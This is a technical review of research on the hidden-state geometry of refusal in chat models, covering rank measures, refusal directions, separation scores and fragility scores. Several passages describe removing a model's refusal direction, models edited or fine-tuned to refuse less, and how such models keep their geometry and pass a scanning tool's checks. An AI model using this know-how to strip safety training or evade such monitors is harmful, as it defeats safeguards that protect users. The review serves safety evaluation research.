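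In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then kept only the k strongest directions of the resulting change in each weight matrix. They define effective rank as the smallest k that brings the rate of harmful answers to within one percentage point of the fully trained model's. The effective rank was 6 for the model with the most training data and 3 for the others they report, including versions of Mistral 7B v0.3.

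The same changes have a much higher rank by any measure based on variance. In the Llama models, the ten strongest directions held 39% to 47% of the size of the change, or about 15% to 22% of its squared size, which is the quantity comparable to variance. Even 2,000 directions held only about 93%. A 95% cut-off would therefore give a rank of around 2,000 or more, even though three or six directions per matrix are enough to restore refusals. The other directions may hold what the model learned about being helpful, since the data covered both refusal and helpfulness. The three or six directions are counted per matrix, in a model with more than 200 weight matrices, and the test used only 100 plainly worded harmful requests.

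The map between hidden states comes from Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to resist harmful requests that attackers had disguised, using 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless examples. If x is a hidden state before fine-tuning, they found the matrix A and offset b for which Ax + b comes closest to the state afterwards:

$$\min_{A,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_{\text{after}}-(A\,x_{\text{before}}+b)\rVert^2$$

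They then took the singular values of A − I, where I is the identity matrix, and counted how many directions accounted for a chosen percentage of their summed squares. They call this count effective rank, but it is the same kind of measure as the 95%-variance rank. It leaves out any shift that is the same for every prompt, because b absorbs it, so A − I would be zero if fine-tuning moved all the hidden states by one fixed vector.

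After supervised training, the number of dimensions was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and was 1 again at the last layer. After DPO, it kept rising to the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that DPO's preference pairs lead to more varied output. A simpler explanation is that the supervised model only had to choose between two labels, which requires only one direction at the last layer. Pan and colleagues call the supervised targets refusals in the main text, but according to their appendix, the model learned to label each prompt as safe or unsafe. The final count of 1 may therefore have little to do with supervised training on written refusals.

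The dominant direction at each later layer predicted whether the model would refuse. Weaker directions responded to features of the disguises, such as a fictional setting or a role for the model to play. Removing the dominant direction of a later layer eliminated the refusals the model had learned, while removing one weak direction affected only the refusal of one type of disguise. So even when one direction dominates a change, weaker ones can also affect behaviour.

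*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) measured the spread of the hidden states themselves by counting the principal components needed to explain 80% of their variance. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused required considerably more components than harmful requests did. This may be because mistaken refusals have a more complicated structure, or only because the requests were more varied.

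### Why refusals that begin alike concentrate the gradients

None of this explains why so much of refusal lies along one direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that the cause is repetitive training data, where most refusals start with the same word. The evidence comes from the chat version of OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers and 2,048-dimensional hidden states.

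The first step is to describe the hidden states. For n harmful prompts with last-token states h₁ to h_n, Labunets subtracts the harmless mean m₋ from each state and stacks the results:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}(h_1-m_-)^{\top}\\ \vdots\\ (h_n-m_-)^{\top}\end{pmatrix}$$

The average row of R is m₊ − m₋, the refusal direction. Labunets measures the stable rank of R, the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. Since nobody has subtracted the harmful mean, the shift that all harmful prompts share is included. If V is the total variance of the harmful prompts, and no single direction dominates it, then

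$$\operatorname{srank}(R)\approx 1+\frac{V}{\lVert m_+-m_-\rVert^2}$$

A stable rank of 2 therefore means the variance among harmful prompts is about as large as the squared distance between the harmful and harmless means. A value near 1 means the shift between the two means is much larger than the differences among harmful prompts. Differences in topic and style between the two prompt collections can add to this shift, just as they can inflate separation.

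The next step is to ask how training would move a hidden state. Suppose the training response begins with token r. Each token k in the vocabulary has a vector w_k, and the model scores the token by multiplying w_k with the final hidden state h. After the model has turned these scores into probabilities p_k, the loss for the first token is −log p_r, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_h(-\log p_r)=-w_r+\sum_k p_k w_k$$

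Training moves h against the gradient, towards the vector of the correct first token and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful prompt gets the same push towards the vector for "I". If some refusals begin with "Sorry" or "That", the pushes differ between prompts.

To see how much this matters, Labunets records the first tokens of N refusals in a matrix E. Each row stands for one refusal and each column for one token in the vocabulary. A row has a 1 in the column of its first token and 0 everywhere else. The lemma says that the stable rank of E is one over the share of the most common first token:

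$$\operatorname{srank}(E)=\frac{N}{\max_k c_k}=\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

Here c_k is the number of refusals that begin with token k, and f_k = c_k/N is its share.

The proof uses the matrix EᵀE, whose entries come from multiplying pairs of columns of E entry by entry and adding up the products. Two different columns never have a 1 in the same row, because each refusal has only one first token, so their products add up to 0. Multiplying a column by itself gives c_k, the number of 1s in it. EᵀE is therefore diagonal, and its diagonal entries, the counts c_k, are the squared singular values of E. They add up to N, and the largest is the count of the most common token. Dividing one by the other gives the result.

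If all the refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 1. If they are split equally among four first tokens, it is 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the refusals and the others for 10% each, it is only 1.43, so adding a few rare alternatives to a standard opening barely raises the stable rank.

The gradients can be less varied than the openings. Suppose the vectors for "I" and "Sorry" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model currently expects "Sure", whose vector is (−1, −1). The push is (2, 1) for a refusal that begins with "I" and (1, 2) for one that begins with "Sorry". If half the refusals begin with each word, the targets have a stable rank of 2, but the pushes have a stable rank of only 10/9, or about 1.11, because both move away from "Sure". When Labunets paired 80 fixed prompts with 1 to 16 different openings, the stable rank of the last-layer gradients rose but soon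 levelled off for this reason.

Refusal directions are most effective in the middle of the network, so the effect must also persist as gradients pass back to those layers. Labunets proves that multiplying by an invertible matrix changes the stable rank by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest stretch to its smallest. This bound is too loose to be of much use, because one map fitted between layers 15 and 7 had a κ of 15.4, which allows a factor of 238. However, the gradients' stable rank was 1.9 to 2.5 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15 in all nine settings, so the variety of the openings was still reflected at the earlier layer.

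### What happened in OLMo 2

Labunets first tracked refusal across Ai2's released checkpoints, using 60 AdvBench prompts. The base model refused very little, and the difference of means had almost no effect on its refusals. The SFT, DPO, intermediate RLVR and final checkpoints all refused nearly every prompt. From SFT onwards, the refusal directions were almost the same and the stable ranks of R largely overlapped. In contrast, effective rank on web text in Tulu 3.1 changed from stage to stage.

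Yet removing the refusal direction had a much smaller effect at the SFT checkpoint than at the later ones. Stable rank can't explain this, because it barely differed across the checkpoints. Ai2 changed the data, the objective and the number of updates from stage to stage, so the comparison does not show which change mattered.

Labunets tested whether refusal training could have produced this geometry by taking one tiny training step on a single prompt, recording how the prompt's hidden state moved, and restoring the weights before the next prompt. Steps towards a refusal moved the hidden states along the refusal direction, and steps towards other text moved them the opposite way. The movements and R both had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, far below the limit of 60 set by the number of prompts. The match between them was weaker beyond the average direction. At layer 7, the overlap between their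 other main directions depended more on the prompt collection than on whether the target was a refusal.

This is consistent with the explanation, but the steps didn't repeat the original training. They started from the finished chat model, which already had a refusal direction. Making such a model more likely to refuse would probably move its states along that direction, regardless of how the direction arose.

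The most direct evidence comes from new fine-tuning. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model normally answers and trained copies of it to refuse them. The refusals were divided as evenly as possible among 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, depending on the copy. By the lemma, the stable ranks of the targets were 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. The last two are below 12 and 16 because 40 does not divide evenly by either number. For each copy, Labunets used the first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the copies started from similar refusal rates.

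More openings led to a higher stable rank of R, especially in the middle and late layers, and to more robust refusals. At any point in training, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. On 40 questions, the difference is seven refusals, which a different random seed might change, so the trend across all five copies is better evidence than a comparison of any two.

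A second experiment kept the model fixed and varied the prompts, using sets of 80 whose refusals in the dataset had more or fewer distinct openings. Stable rank also rose with the number of openings in this experiment, and removing the direction had a slightly smaller effect on the refusal rate. However, the sets contained different requests, so those with more varied refusals may also have covered more varied topics, which would raise the stable rank of R even if the openings had no effect.

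Labunets lists several limits. The study covers one small model, English prompts and small samples, and it estimates and tests each direction on the same prompts. The theory applies to the first token of supervised refusals, not to later tokens or to DPO and RLVR. The experiments remove only a single direction, and removing all the directions might still suppress a refusal that is spread over several. Stable rank also doesn't measure how much a layer affects refusal, so a layer with a high stable rank can have little effect on it.

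### When weaker refusals come with a higher rank

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, report results that seem to support the opposite conclusion. They wanted to find ordinary training examples that weaken a model's refusals, so they scored each example by whether its hidden state was closer to those of harmful answers or to those of refusals. They then fine-tuned models on the 1,000 highest-scoring or 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. The table gives the rate of harmful answers to DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, when the examples came from Alpaca.

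| Model | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 random examples | 1,000 highest-scoring | 1,000 lowest-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.25% | 25% | 52% | 0.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.25% | 22.5% | 49.5% | 0.25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.25% | 27.5% | 44.5% | 0.25% |

In all three models, fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples also gave a higher effective rank on the harmful requests than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring ones, and the gap grew towards the later layers. Li, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that more varied directions compromise safety, whereas Labunets associates a higher rank with more robust refusals.

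The two studies differ in what they measure and in the outcomes they test. Labunets computes the stable rank of R, which describes one model's hidden states, and tests whether refusals survive the removal of a direction. The filtering study applies Roy and Vetterli's entropy formula to the transformation matrix A, which describes how fine-tuning changed the hidden states, and counts harmful answers from an otherwise unmodified model.

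The filtering result itself also calls for caution. DirectHarm4 has 400 prompts, but each row of A has 4,096 unknown entries in the Llama models, so infinitely many matrices fit the data perfectly and the rank depends on which one the software returns. Pan and colleagues have a milder version of this problem, with 2,600 training examples. The filtering paper also refers to the effective rank of A, whereas Pan and colleagues used A − I. If fine-tuning changed nothing, A would be the identity matrix, which has the highest possible effective rank, and A − I would be zero.

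Response length could also matter, because training on long, varied responses might change the hidden states in more directions than training on short ones, whatever the effect on safety. For Llama 3, the highest-scoring Alpaca responses averaged 354 tokens and about half were point-by-point lists, while the lowest-scoring averaged 47 tokens and almost none were lists.

The two results could both be true. Suppose the harmless mean is at (0, 0), two harmful prompts have hidden states (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the model refuses when the first coordinate is large. The stable rank of R is 34/32, or 1.06. Now suppose fine-tuning divides the first coordinate by four, leaving (1, 1) and (1, −1). The model will probably stop refusing, and the stable rank rises to 2. The change A − I has rank 1 because it affects only the first coordinate.

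Training could instead have enlarged the second coordinate, giving (4, 4) and (4, −4). The stable rank would again be 2, but the signal for refusal would be as strong as before. A higher stable rank can therefore mean that refusal has gained extra directions or lost its main one, and we need the refusal rate to tell which. Labunets compared the fine-tuned copies at similar refusal rates, which largely rules out the loss of the main direction in that study, but in the filtering study refusals had clearly weakened.

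A low rank isn't always a weakness. Perin and colleagues strengthened the six strongest directions of the change in weights in each matrix, which made the change more concentrated. After fine-tuning on the Dolly instructions, the strengthened model gave harmful answers to 7% of requests, compared with 52% for the original. Their defense was against further training, and a model that resists further training may not resist the removal of a direction.

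## What separation shows about safety training in different families

If safety training pushes a model's representations of harmful and harmless requests apart, the size of the gap might show how thoroughly the developer trained the model to refuse. Anyone could then compare Llama with Gemma in under a minute, without sending each model hundreds of harmful requests and judging the replies. Several researchers have scored whole models this way, and their published figures are detailed enough to test the idea.

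### Fourteen models and sixteen pairs of prompts

Messenger built a scanning tool that measures separation for three concepts: harmful content, attempts to override the model's instructions, and requests the model should refuse. The tool uses a different set of 16 prompt pairs for each concept and keeps the highest-scoring layer between 40% and 80% of the way up the network. A model passes if the lowest of its three scores is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and fails below 2.

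Messenger also sent each model 20 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and searched the start of each reply for refusal phrases. The table gives separation for harmful content.

| Model | Type | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chat | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Chat | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | 38% |
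| Gemma 2 2B | Chat | 4.80 | 2.87–8.01 | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Chat | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Chat | 4.55 | 3.23–6.70 | 57% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Chat | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
| DarkIdol (from Llama 3.1 8B) | Fine-tuned to refuse less | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, altered | Edited to refuse less | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, altered | Edited to refuse less | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
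| Dolphin 2.9.4 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Trained without refusals | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | 82% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | Trained without refusals | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Base | 0.48 | 0.52–1.63 | 88% |

The clearest result is in the Llama models, where separation rises from 0.69 in the Llama 3.1 8B base model to 5.67 in the chat version, after Meta's post-training. The intervals are far apart. Separation also rises in Llama 3.2 3B, again with intervals far apart. Messenger did not scan base versions of the Qwen, Gemma or Mistral models, so these figures can't show whether post-training had a similar effect in those families.

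The chat models are much harder to rank. Six of the seven score between 4.55 and 8.37, but all six intervals include the values from 4.03 to 6.50. The three Llama models alone span that full range of scores, while Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B are within about one standard deviation of each other. Only Mistral's interval lies entirely below the others, ending at 2.74, just under the lowest value in any of them. Even this gap may depend on the method, since Lee and colleagues measured a separation of 6.2 in the same checkpoint with chat formatting.

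Messenger calculated the intervals by resampling the 16 pairs with replacement and recalculating the separation, 1,000 times. Across the 14 models and three concepts, the median interval is 3.4 wide, and 62% of the intervals include the pass mark of 3.5. Llama 3.2 3B's score of 8.37 is above its own interval. Messenger attributes this to an upward bias in single scores and recommends quoting the lower end of the interval instead. Only two of the seven chat models would then pass on harmful content. But both base models score below their own intervals, which an upward bias can't explain, so the intervals may not be reliable either.

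The thresholds came from these 14 models. As a partial check, Messenger left out one model at a time, reset the thresholds using the other 13, and classified the one left out. This gave the expected label for 10 of the 14 models (71%). Always answering "pass" would score 50%, since half of the models carry that label. With so few models, the 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 45% to 88%.

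Two of the four errors may be faults in the labels. The thresholds classified Mistral as a "fail". Its label is "pass" because it is an ordinary chat model, but it complied with 95% of the harmful requests. The thresholds also classified the altered Llama as a "fail", while its label is "warning" although it complied with 93% of them.

### Whether separation predicts refusals

Across all 14 models, higher separation went with lower compliance (r = −0.546, p = 0.043). The rank correlation was weaker, at −0.423, and not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

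Much of this link comes from mixing ordinary chat models with base models and models trained without refusals, and these groups differ in far more than separation. The compliance measure may also exaggerate the contrast, because a base model often continues the text instead of answering, and a search for refusal phrases would probably count that as compliance.

The link is useful for comparing families only if it holds among ordinary chat models. The correlation for the seven chat models, calculated from Messenger's table, is −0.56, but it is 0.04 without Mistral. The apparent link in this group therefore depends entirely on one model. A real relationship can't be ruled out, because a correlation of 0.04 among six models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.80 to 0.82.

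Models with similar separation can comply with harmful requests at very different rates. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B have separations of 4.66 and 5.67, yet Gemma complied with 5% of the harmful requests and Llama with 57%. Twenty requests are enough to establish that difference, since the 95% intervals, roughly 1% to 24% for Gemma and 36% to 76% for Llama, do not overlap. Llama 3.2 1B has almost the same separation as Gemma 2 9B and also complied with 57%.

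The two families do seem to differ in behaviour in these data. The two Gemma models complied with 5% and 15% of the requests, and the three Llama models with 30% to 57%. Separation does not reflect this difference. If it measured the strength of safety training, the Llama models would on average appear to have the stronger training.

### Models that keep their separation and stop refusing

Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026), the launch announcement for Messenger's tool, says that the geometric structure "collapses" when someone removes a model's safety training. Messenger's paper makes a weaker claim because two of the altered models kept nearly all their separation.

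The altered copy of Gemma 2 9B has a separation of 4.54, compared with 4.66 for the original, but it complied with all 20 requests. DarkIdol has a separation of 5.45, compared with 5.67 for the Llama model it came from, and complied almost every time. Separation at other layers did not reveal this compliance in either model. From 20% to 90% of the way up the network, the altered Gemma's separation nearly matched the original's at each layer, and DarkIdol's never fell below 4.

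The tool has a second check for a model presented as a copy of a known original. It compares the two models' harmful-versus-harmless directions, requiring a cosine similarity above 0.8 and a change in separation of less than 20%. Messenger reports that the altered Gemma fails this check, but its average similarity is 0.83 and its separation changed by about 15%, both within the stated limits. The similarity drops to 0.70 in some middle layers, so the result depends on which layer is used. DarkIdol passes both checks. Messenger concludes that measurements of this kind can't detect such a model and that users should also test behaviour.

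Two altered models may not be representative, but a much larger experiment found a similar result. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 versions of eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, all fine-tuned only on harmless data. The researchers trained a linear probe on each original chat model, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as it had in the original model, even in versions that complied with most harmful requests.

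The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, just before the answer begins. There, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless requests, which stayed where they were. The shift was larger in models whose compliance had risen more, and largest for the requests that a model went on to answer. This fits the earlier finding that a model represents harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt.

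High separation therefore doesn't guarantee refusal. A measurement at the end of the template is more closely connected to behaviour, but the same experiment established this by comparing each model with its own starting point. That doesn't show that the position of harmful requests can be used to rank Llama against Gemma.

### A score for fragile refusals

Lee and colleagues wanted to predict how easily a model would lose its refusals in later training. Their Geometric Fragility Score adds up one term per layer:

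$$\mathrm{GFS}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}w_\ell\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1-|\cos(v_\ell,r_\ell)|\big)$$

For layer ℓ, v_ℓ is the contrastive direction described earlier, which has high variance in the chat model and low variance in its base model, and d_ℓ is the separation along that direction. The weight w_ℓ is ℓ/L, where L is the number of layers, so later layers count for more. The last factor depends on the angle between v_ℓ and r_ℓ, the difference-of-means refusal direction. It is 1 when the two directions are perpendicular and 0 when they coincide.

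If layer 16 of 32 has a separation of 3 and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.33, the layer adds 0.5 × 3 × 0.67, or about 1.0, to the score. The total is high when harmful and harmless prompts are well separated, mainly in late layers and along directions other than the usual refusal direction. A high total is meant to indicate that refusals are fragile.

A low total is harder to interpret because it could mean either that the prompts separate widely along the refusal direction, which Lee and colleagues associate with durable refusals, or that they hardly separate at all. A model with no safety training could score near zero. Lee and colleagues therefore limit their main claim to models that already refuse nearly all harmful requests.

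They scored sixteen models on raw prompts. The training labels in the table are theirs.

| Rank | Model | Label | Peak separation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B | DPO | 3.65 | 2.333 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B DPO | DPO | 3.93 | 2.285 |
| 3 | Zephyr 7B | DPO | 4.51 | 2.185 |
| 4 | Notus 7B | DPO | 4.18 | 2.126 |
| 5 | Qwen 2.5 14B | RLHF + SFT | 3.28 | 1.899 |
| 6 | Llama 3.2 3B | RLHF + SFT | 3.43 | 1.868 |
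| 7 | Qwen 2.5 7B | RLHF + SFT | 3.01 | 1.670 |
| 8 | Llama 3.1 8B | RLHF + SFT | 2.44 | 1.597 |
| 9 | Orpo-Llama-3-8B | ORPO | 2.93 | 1.557 |
| 10 | Qwen 2.5 32B | RLHF + SFT | 3.27 | 1.484 |
| 11 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | RLHF + SFT | 2.72 | 1.469 |
| 12 | Qwen 2.5 3B | RLHF + SFT | 2.46 | 1.468 |
| 13 | Gemma 2 9B | RLHF + SFT | 3.38 | 1.315 |
| 14 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | SFT | 3.53 | 1.279 |
| 15 | Yi 1.5 9B | RLHF + SFT | 3.08 | 0.962 |
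| 16 | Mistral Nemo 12B | RLHF + SFT | 3.00 | 0.160 |

ORPO is another method of training on preferred and rejected responses, which needs no reference model.

The four models labelled DPO take the first four places. A random order would produce this once in 1,820 times. However, three of the four derive from Mistral 7B, so the four cases are not independent. The recipes are also more similar than the labels suggest, since Meta and Alibaba also used DPO for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which rank between fifth and twelfth. The recipe for Mistral 7B v0.3 is unpublished, and Lee and colleagues label the model RLHF in this ranking but SFT elsewhere in the paper.

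The 7-billion-parameter Mistral models provide a little evidence for an effect of DPO. Mistral AI's first chat version, labelled SFT, scores 1.28, while the three DPO models score 2.13 to 2.33. But different developers built those three using different data, and either difference could also explain the higher scores. Lee and colleagues call the DPO result a hypothesis that needs testing on more models.

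The ranking does not follow family either. Models derived from Mistral AI's releases rank first, third and fourth, but also eleventh, fourteenth and last.

### Two scales for one score

The published scores do not fit the formula with weights of exactly ℓ/L. In a model with 32 layers, those weights add up to 16.5. For Llama 3.1 8B to score 1.597, the separation in a typical layer would have to be about 0.10 after the reduction for overlap with the refusal direction. The average overlap in this model is a cosine similarity of 0.16, which reduces the separation by 16%. The typical separation before the reduction would therefore be about 0.12, a twentieth of the model's peak.

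The numbers make more sense if the weights add up to 1, which turns the sum into a weighted average. The same score then implies a typical separation of about 1.9, reasonably close to the peak of 2.44. The main formula allows this because its weights need only be proportional to ℓ/L, but the pseudocode uses ℓ/L itself.

Lee and colleagues also scored eight models with chat formatting, and reported a median of 7.5 for the DPO models and 6.7 for the others. These values do fit a plain sum. With equal weights of 1/L, which give a simple average, the corresponding medians are 0.52 and 0.42. The paper therefore appears to report scores on two different scales, so the two sets can't be compared directly. A plain sum would also favour deep models. The total weight is 24.5 in the 48-layer Yi model but 16.5 in a 32-layer one, so the Yi model would score about 50% higher even if separation and overlap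 were the same at every relative depth.

### Testing the score with harmless fine-tuning

The score would be more convincing if its directions controlled refusal. Lee and colleagues tested this in six models by removing one direction at a time and counting refusals on 100 AdvBench requests. Two models refused almost everything or almost nothing before any removal, which left four where a drop could appear.

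In each of the four models, removing at least one direction clearly reduced refusals. But removing the contrastive direction, which the score uses, clearly reduced them only in Mistral 7B v0.2, from 31% to 9%. Removing it from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B did not reduce refusals at all. The direction whose removal reduced refusals was the first principal component in Llama and the difference of means in Qwen. So the score may measure separation along a direction that has little to do with whether the model refuses.

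The score could still be a useful predictor even if it does not measure the mechanism. Fine-tuning on benign tasks is a good test of this because its effects are hard to anticipate. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that training on benign tasks such as mathematics tutoring unpredictably weakens safety behaviour.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca examples and measured compliance with 50 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 30% of the requests and Mistral 7B v0.3 with 84%, so five of the models were safe at the start.

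| Model | Score | Before | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

Gemma has the lowest score and is the only model that still refused any requests after 200 examples. Lee and colleagues repeated that run with three random seeds and got compliance rates between 48% and 80%, so Gemma's difference from the other models is not due to a single run. They therefore say the score identifies which initially safe model keeps the most refusals.

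Correctly identifying one model out of five is weak evidence, because a random guess would be right one time in five. The other four models all ended at 100%, so the final result doesn't show whether the score ranked them correctly. Gemma also differs from the others in architecture and pretraining, and any trait unique to it would have singled it out just as well. Among the study's four main models, simply counting refusals on AdvBench would also have identified Gemma, which refused 96%.

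Gemma also stopped refusing for part of the test, complying with every request at each size from 10 to 150 examples. Some refusals returned at 200 examples, but Lee and colleagues do not explain why. Someone who had stopped at 100 examples would have found no difference between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring models.

The score fits the results of the smallest fine-tuning runs better. After five examples, Tulu 3, which has the highest score, complied with 80% of the requests, while the other four models complied with at most 4%. But this is another match that had a one-in-five chance of happening at random, and Lee and colleagues did not present it as something the score predicted.

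Gemma's low score comes largely from the overlap term. Its contrastive direction has an average cosine similarity of 0.33 with the refusal direction, about twice the figure for Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama's average overlap, Gemma would score roughly 1.65, close to Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B. Lee and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation, that refusals close to the refusal direction may be harder to erase with a small amount of training.

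Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning can't be assumed safe just because its updates are orthogonal to the directions in the weights that matter for safety, since that orthogonality is unstable and breaks down under gradient descent. This is a reason to doubt that any measurement taken before training can be enough to predict the outcome, because the same starting geometry could lead to different outcomes depending on how training proceeds. Their result concerns weights rather than hidden states, so it doesn't refute the fragility score.

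### Following a conversation through the hidden states

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, measure how hidden states move during a conversation. They first find the subspace that contains most of the variation in hidden states across harmless conversations. At each turn of a new conversation, they then compute the angle between the hidden states' next movement and the direction that leads straight away from this subspace. A small angle means the hidden states are moving away from those of normal conversation.

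They repeat this for harmless conversations, attacks that approach a harmful request indirectly, conversations that state the harmful request openly, and attacks in which a fixed refusal replaces each of the assistant's replies. To compare two kinds of conversation, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the angles have the same distribution and increases as the distributions overlap less. If D is this divergence, summed over the whole conversation or taken at one stage s, a model's score is

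$$\frac12\cdot\frac{D(\text{attack},\text{harmless})}{D(\text{open},\text{harmless})}+\frac12\cdot\frac{\min_s D_s(\text{attack},\text{refusal})}{\max_s D_s(\text{attack},\text{refusal})}$$

The first ratio is high when an attack stands out from harmless conversation as clearly as an open request does. The second is high when the gap between attacks and refusals stays steady, which Lin and colleagues interpret as resistance that does not collapse late in the conversation. Neither ratio measures the absolute size of the gaps, so a model with a tiny but constant gap between attacks and refusals would get the maximum on the second.

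The score can be computed without generating any text. Lin and colleagues say it costs less than 1% as much as ordinary red-teaming, in which testers attack a model and judge its answers. They also say it reproduces the red-teaming safety ranking of more than 40 models, which they based on each model's average results over 21 testing protocols with more than 7,000 test cases.

Their main evidence is plots for six groups of models, in which the two rankings are nearly identical. They also report that agreement declines mildly as the groups grow, but the text gives no correlation for the full set. The appendix lists the components of the score and the red-teaming results for 36 models. Across 35 of them, the Spearman and Kendall rank correlations are both only about 0.1. A Kendall correlation of 0.1 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

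Llama 3 8B has the lowest separation score of the 35 models, 0.16, but the third-highest safety result in red-teaming, 80. Llama 3 70B has a separation score of 0.62 and a safety result of 59. So even within one family, a model with a much higher separation score can do worse in red-teaming.

Two rankings can agree within selected groups of models and still barely agree overall. There are about 1.9 million ways to choose six models from 36, and two unrelated rankings would match perfectly in roughly 2,700 of them. Lin and colleagues call their groups families but do not explain how they chose the members. Without a selection rule fixed in advance, the six plots can't show that the score would work on a new group.

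The ranking of models also depends on which attacks the conversations come from. When Lin and colleagues compared the rankings from four attack datasets, the average Kendall correlation was 0.54, which means that switching datasets would reverse the order of about 23% of model pairs.

The method looks more promising for following one model through training. Lin and colleagues used DPO to train copies of the same model towards safe responses or away from them, and the divergences rose and fell with the models' behaviour. When they trained towards safe responses, the divergence between attacks and refusals changed before the refusal rate in 74% of runs, by a median of 4.4 training steps. They describe this as an early warning of declining safety, but the divergence changed before unsafe answers did in only 45% of runs, and after them in 48%.

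## Why architecture and measurement choices change the numbers

In Messenger's scan, Llama 3.1 8B separates harmful from harmless requests four times as widely as Mistral 7B v0.3. Lee and colleagues measured the same two models in several ways and found that their separations were much more similar, with Mistral's sometimes larger. The table also includes two other models from their study.

| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral |
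|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger, last token | 5.67 | 1.39 | 4.94 | – |
| Lee, raw prompts, last token | 2.44 | 2.72 | 3.01 | 3.65 |
| Lee, chat format, last token | 7.32 | 7.12 | 7.35 | 2.78 |
| Lee, chat format, average over tokens | 2.89 | 2.05 | 4.63 | 1.98 |
| Lee, chat format, first token | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Mistral's tiny lead at the first token isn't meaningful. The first token's representation can't depend on the request that follows it, and a chat template normally opens with the same marker whatever the user asks. Scores of 0.20 to 0.26 are therefore about what noise would produce with 500 prompts per class.

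Mistral's lead on raw prompts is also fragile, since Llama was ahead again on held-out prompts, at 3.23 to 2.71. Llama's held-out score is well above its raw-prompt peak of 2.44, which would be surprising if the two came from the same settings. A separate table in the paper gives Mistral 7B v0.3 a peak of 6.16 with chat formatting at the last token, almost one standard deviation below the 7.12 shown here. That difference is much larger than Llama's chat-format lead of 0.20.

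Messenger's scan differs from the raw-prompt measurement in at least four ways. Messenger used 16 matched pairs instead of 1,000 prompts from separate collections, and projected onto the difference of means, whereas Lee and colleagues report the largest separation among the components they examined. Messenger also searched only the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth, and tested the direction on the same prompts used to fit it. The scan probably used raw prompts too, since Messenger mentions a chat template only for the behavioural test.

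Sampling error could explain the change in Mistral's score but not the change in Llama's. Messenger's interval for Mistral runs from 0.95 to 2.74 and just includes 2.72, while the interval for Llama starts at 4.03, far above 2.44. The layer range may have mattered for Mistral, whose separation on raw prompts peaks in an early layer as well as a late one. Prompt style may also have mattered, because a model that represents harm weakly but style well would score low on matched pairs and much higher on prompts from different collections. Neither study changed these choices one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference.

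### Templates, tokenizers and the last token

Chat formatting nearly triples the separation score in Llama and Mistral and more than doubles it in Qwen, but lowers it in Nous-Hermes. Nous-Hermes has the highest score of the four models on raw prompts and the lowest with chat formatting, so no fixed correction can convert between raw and chat-formatted scores.

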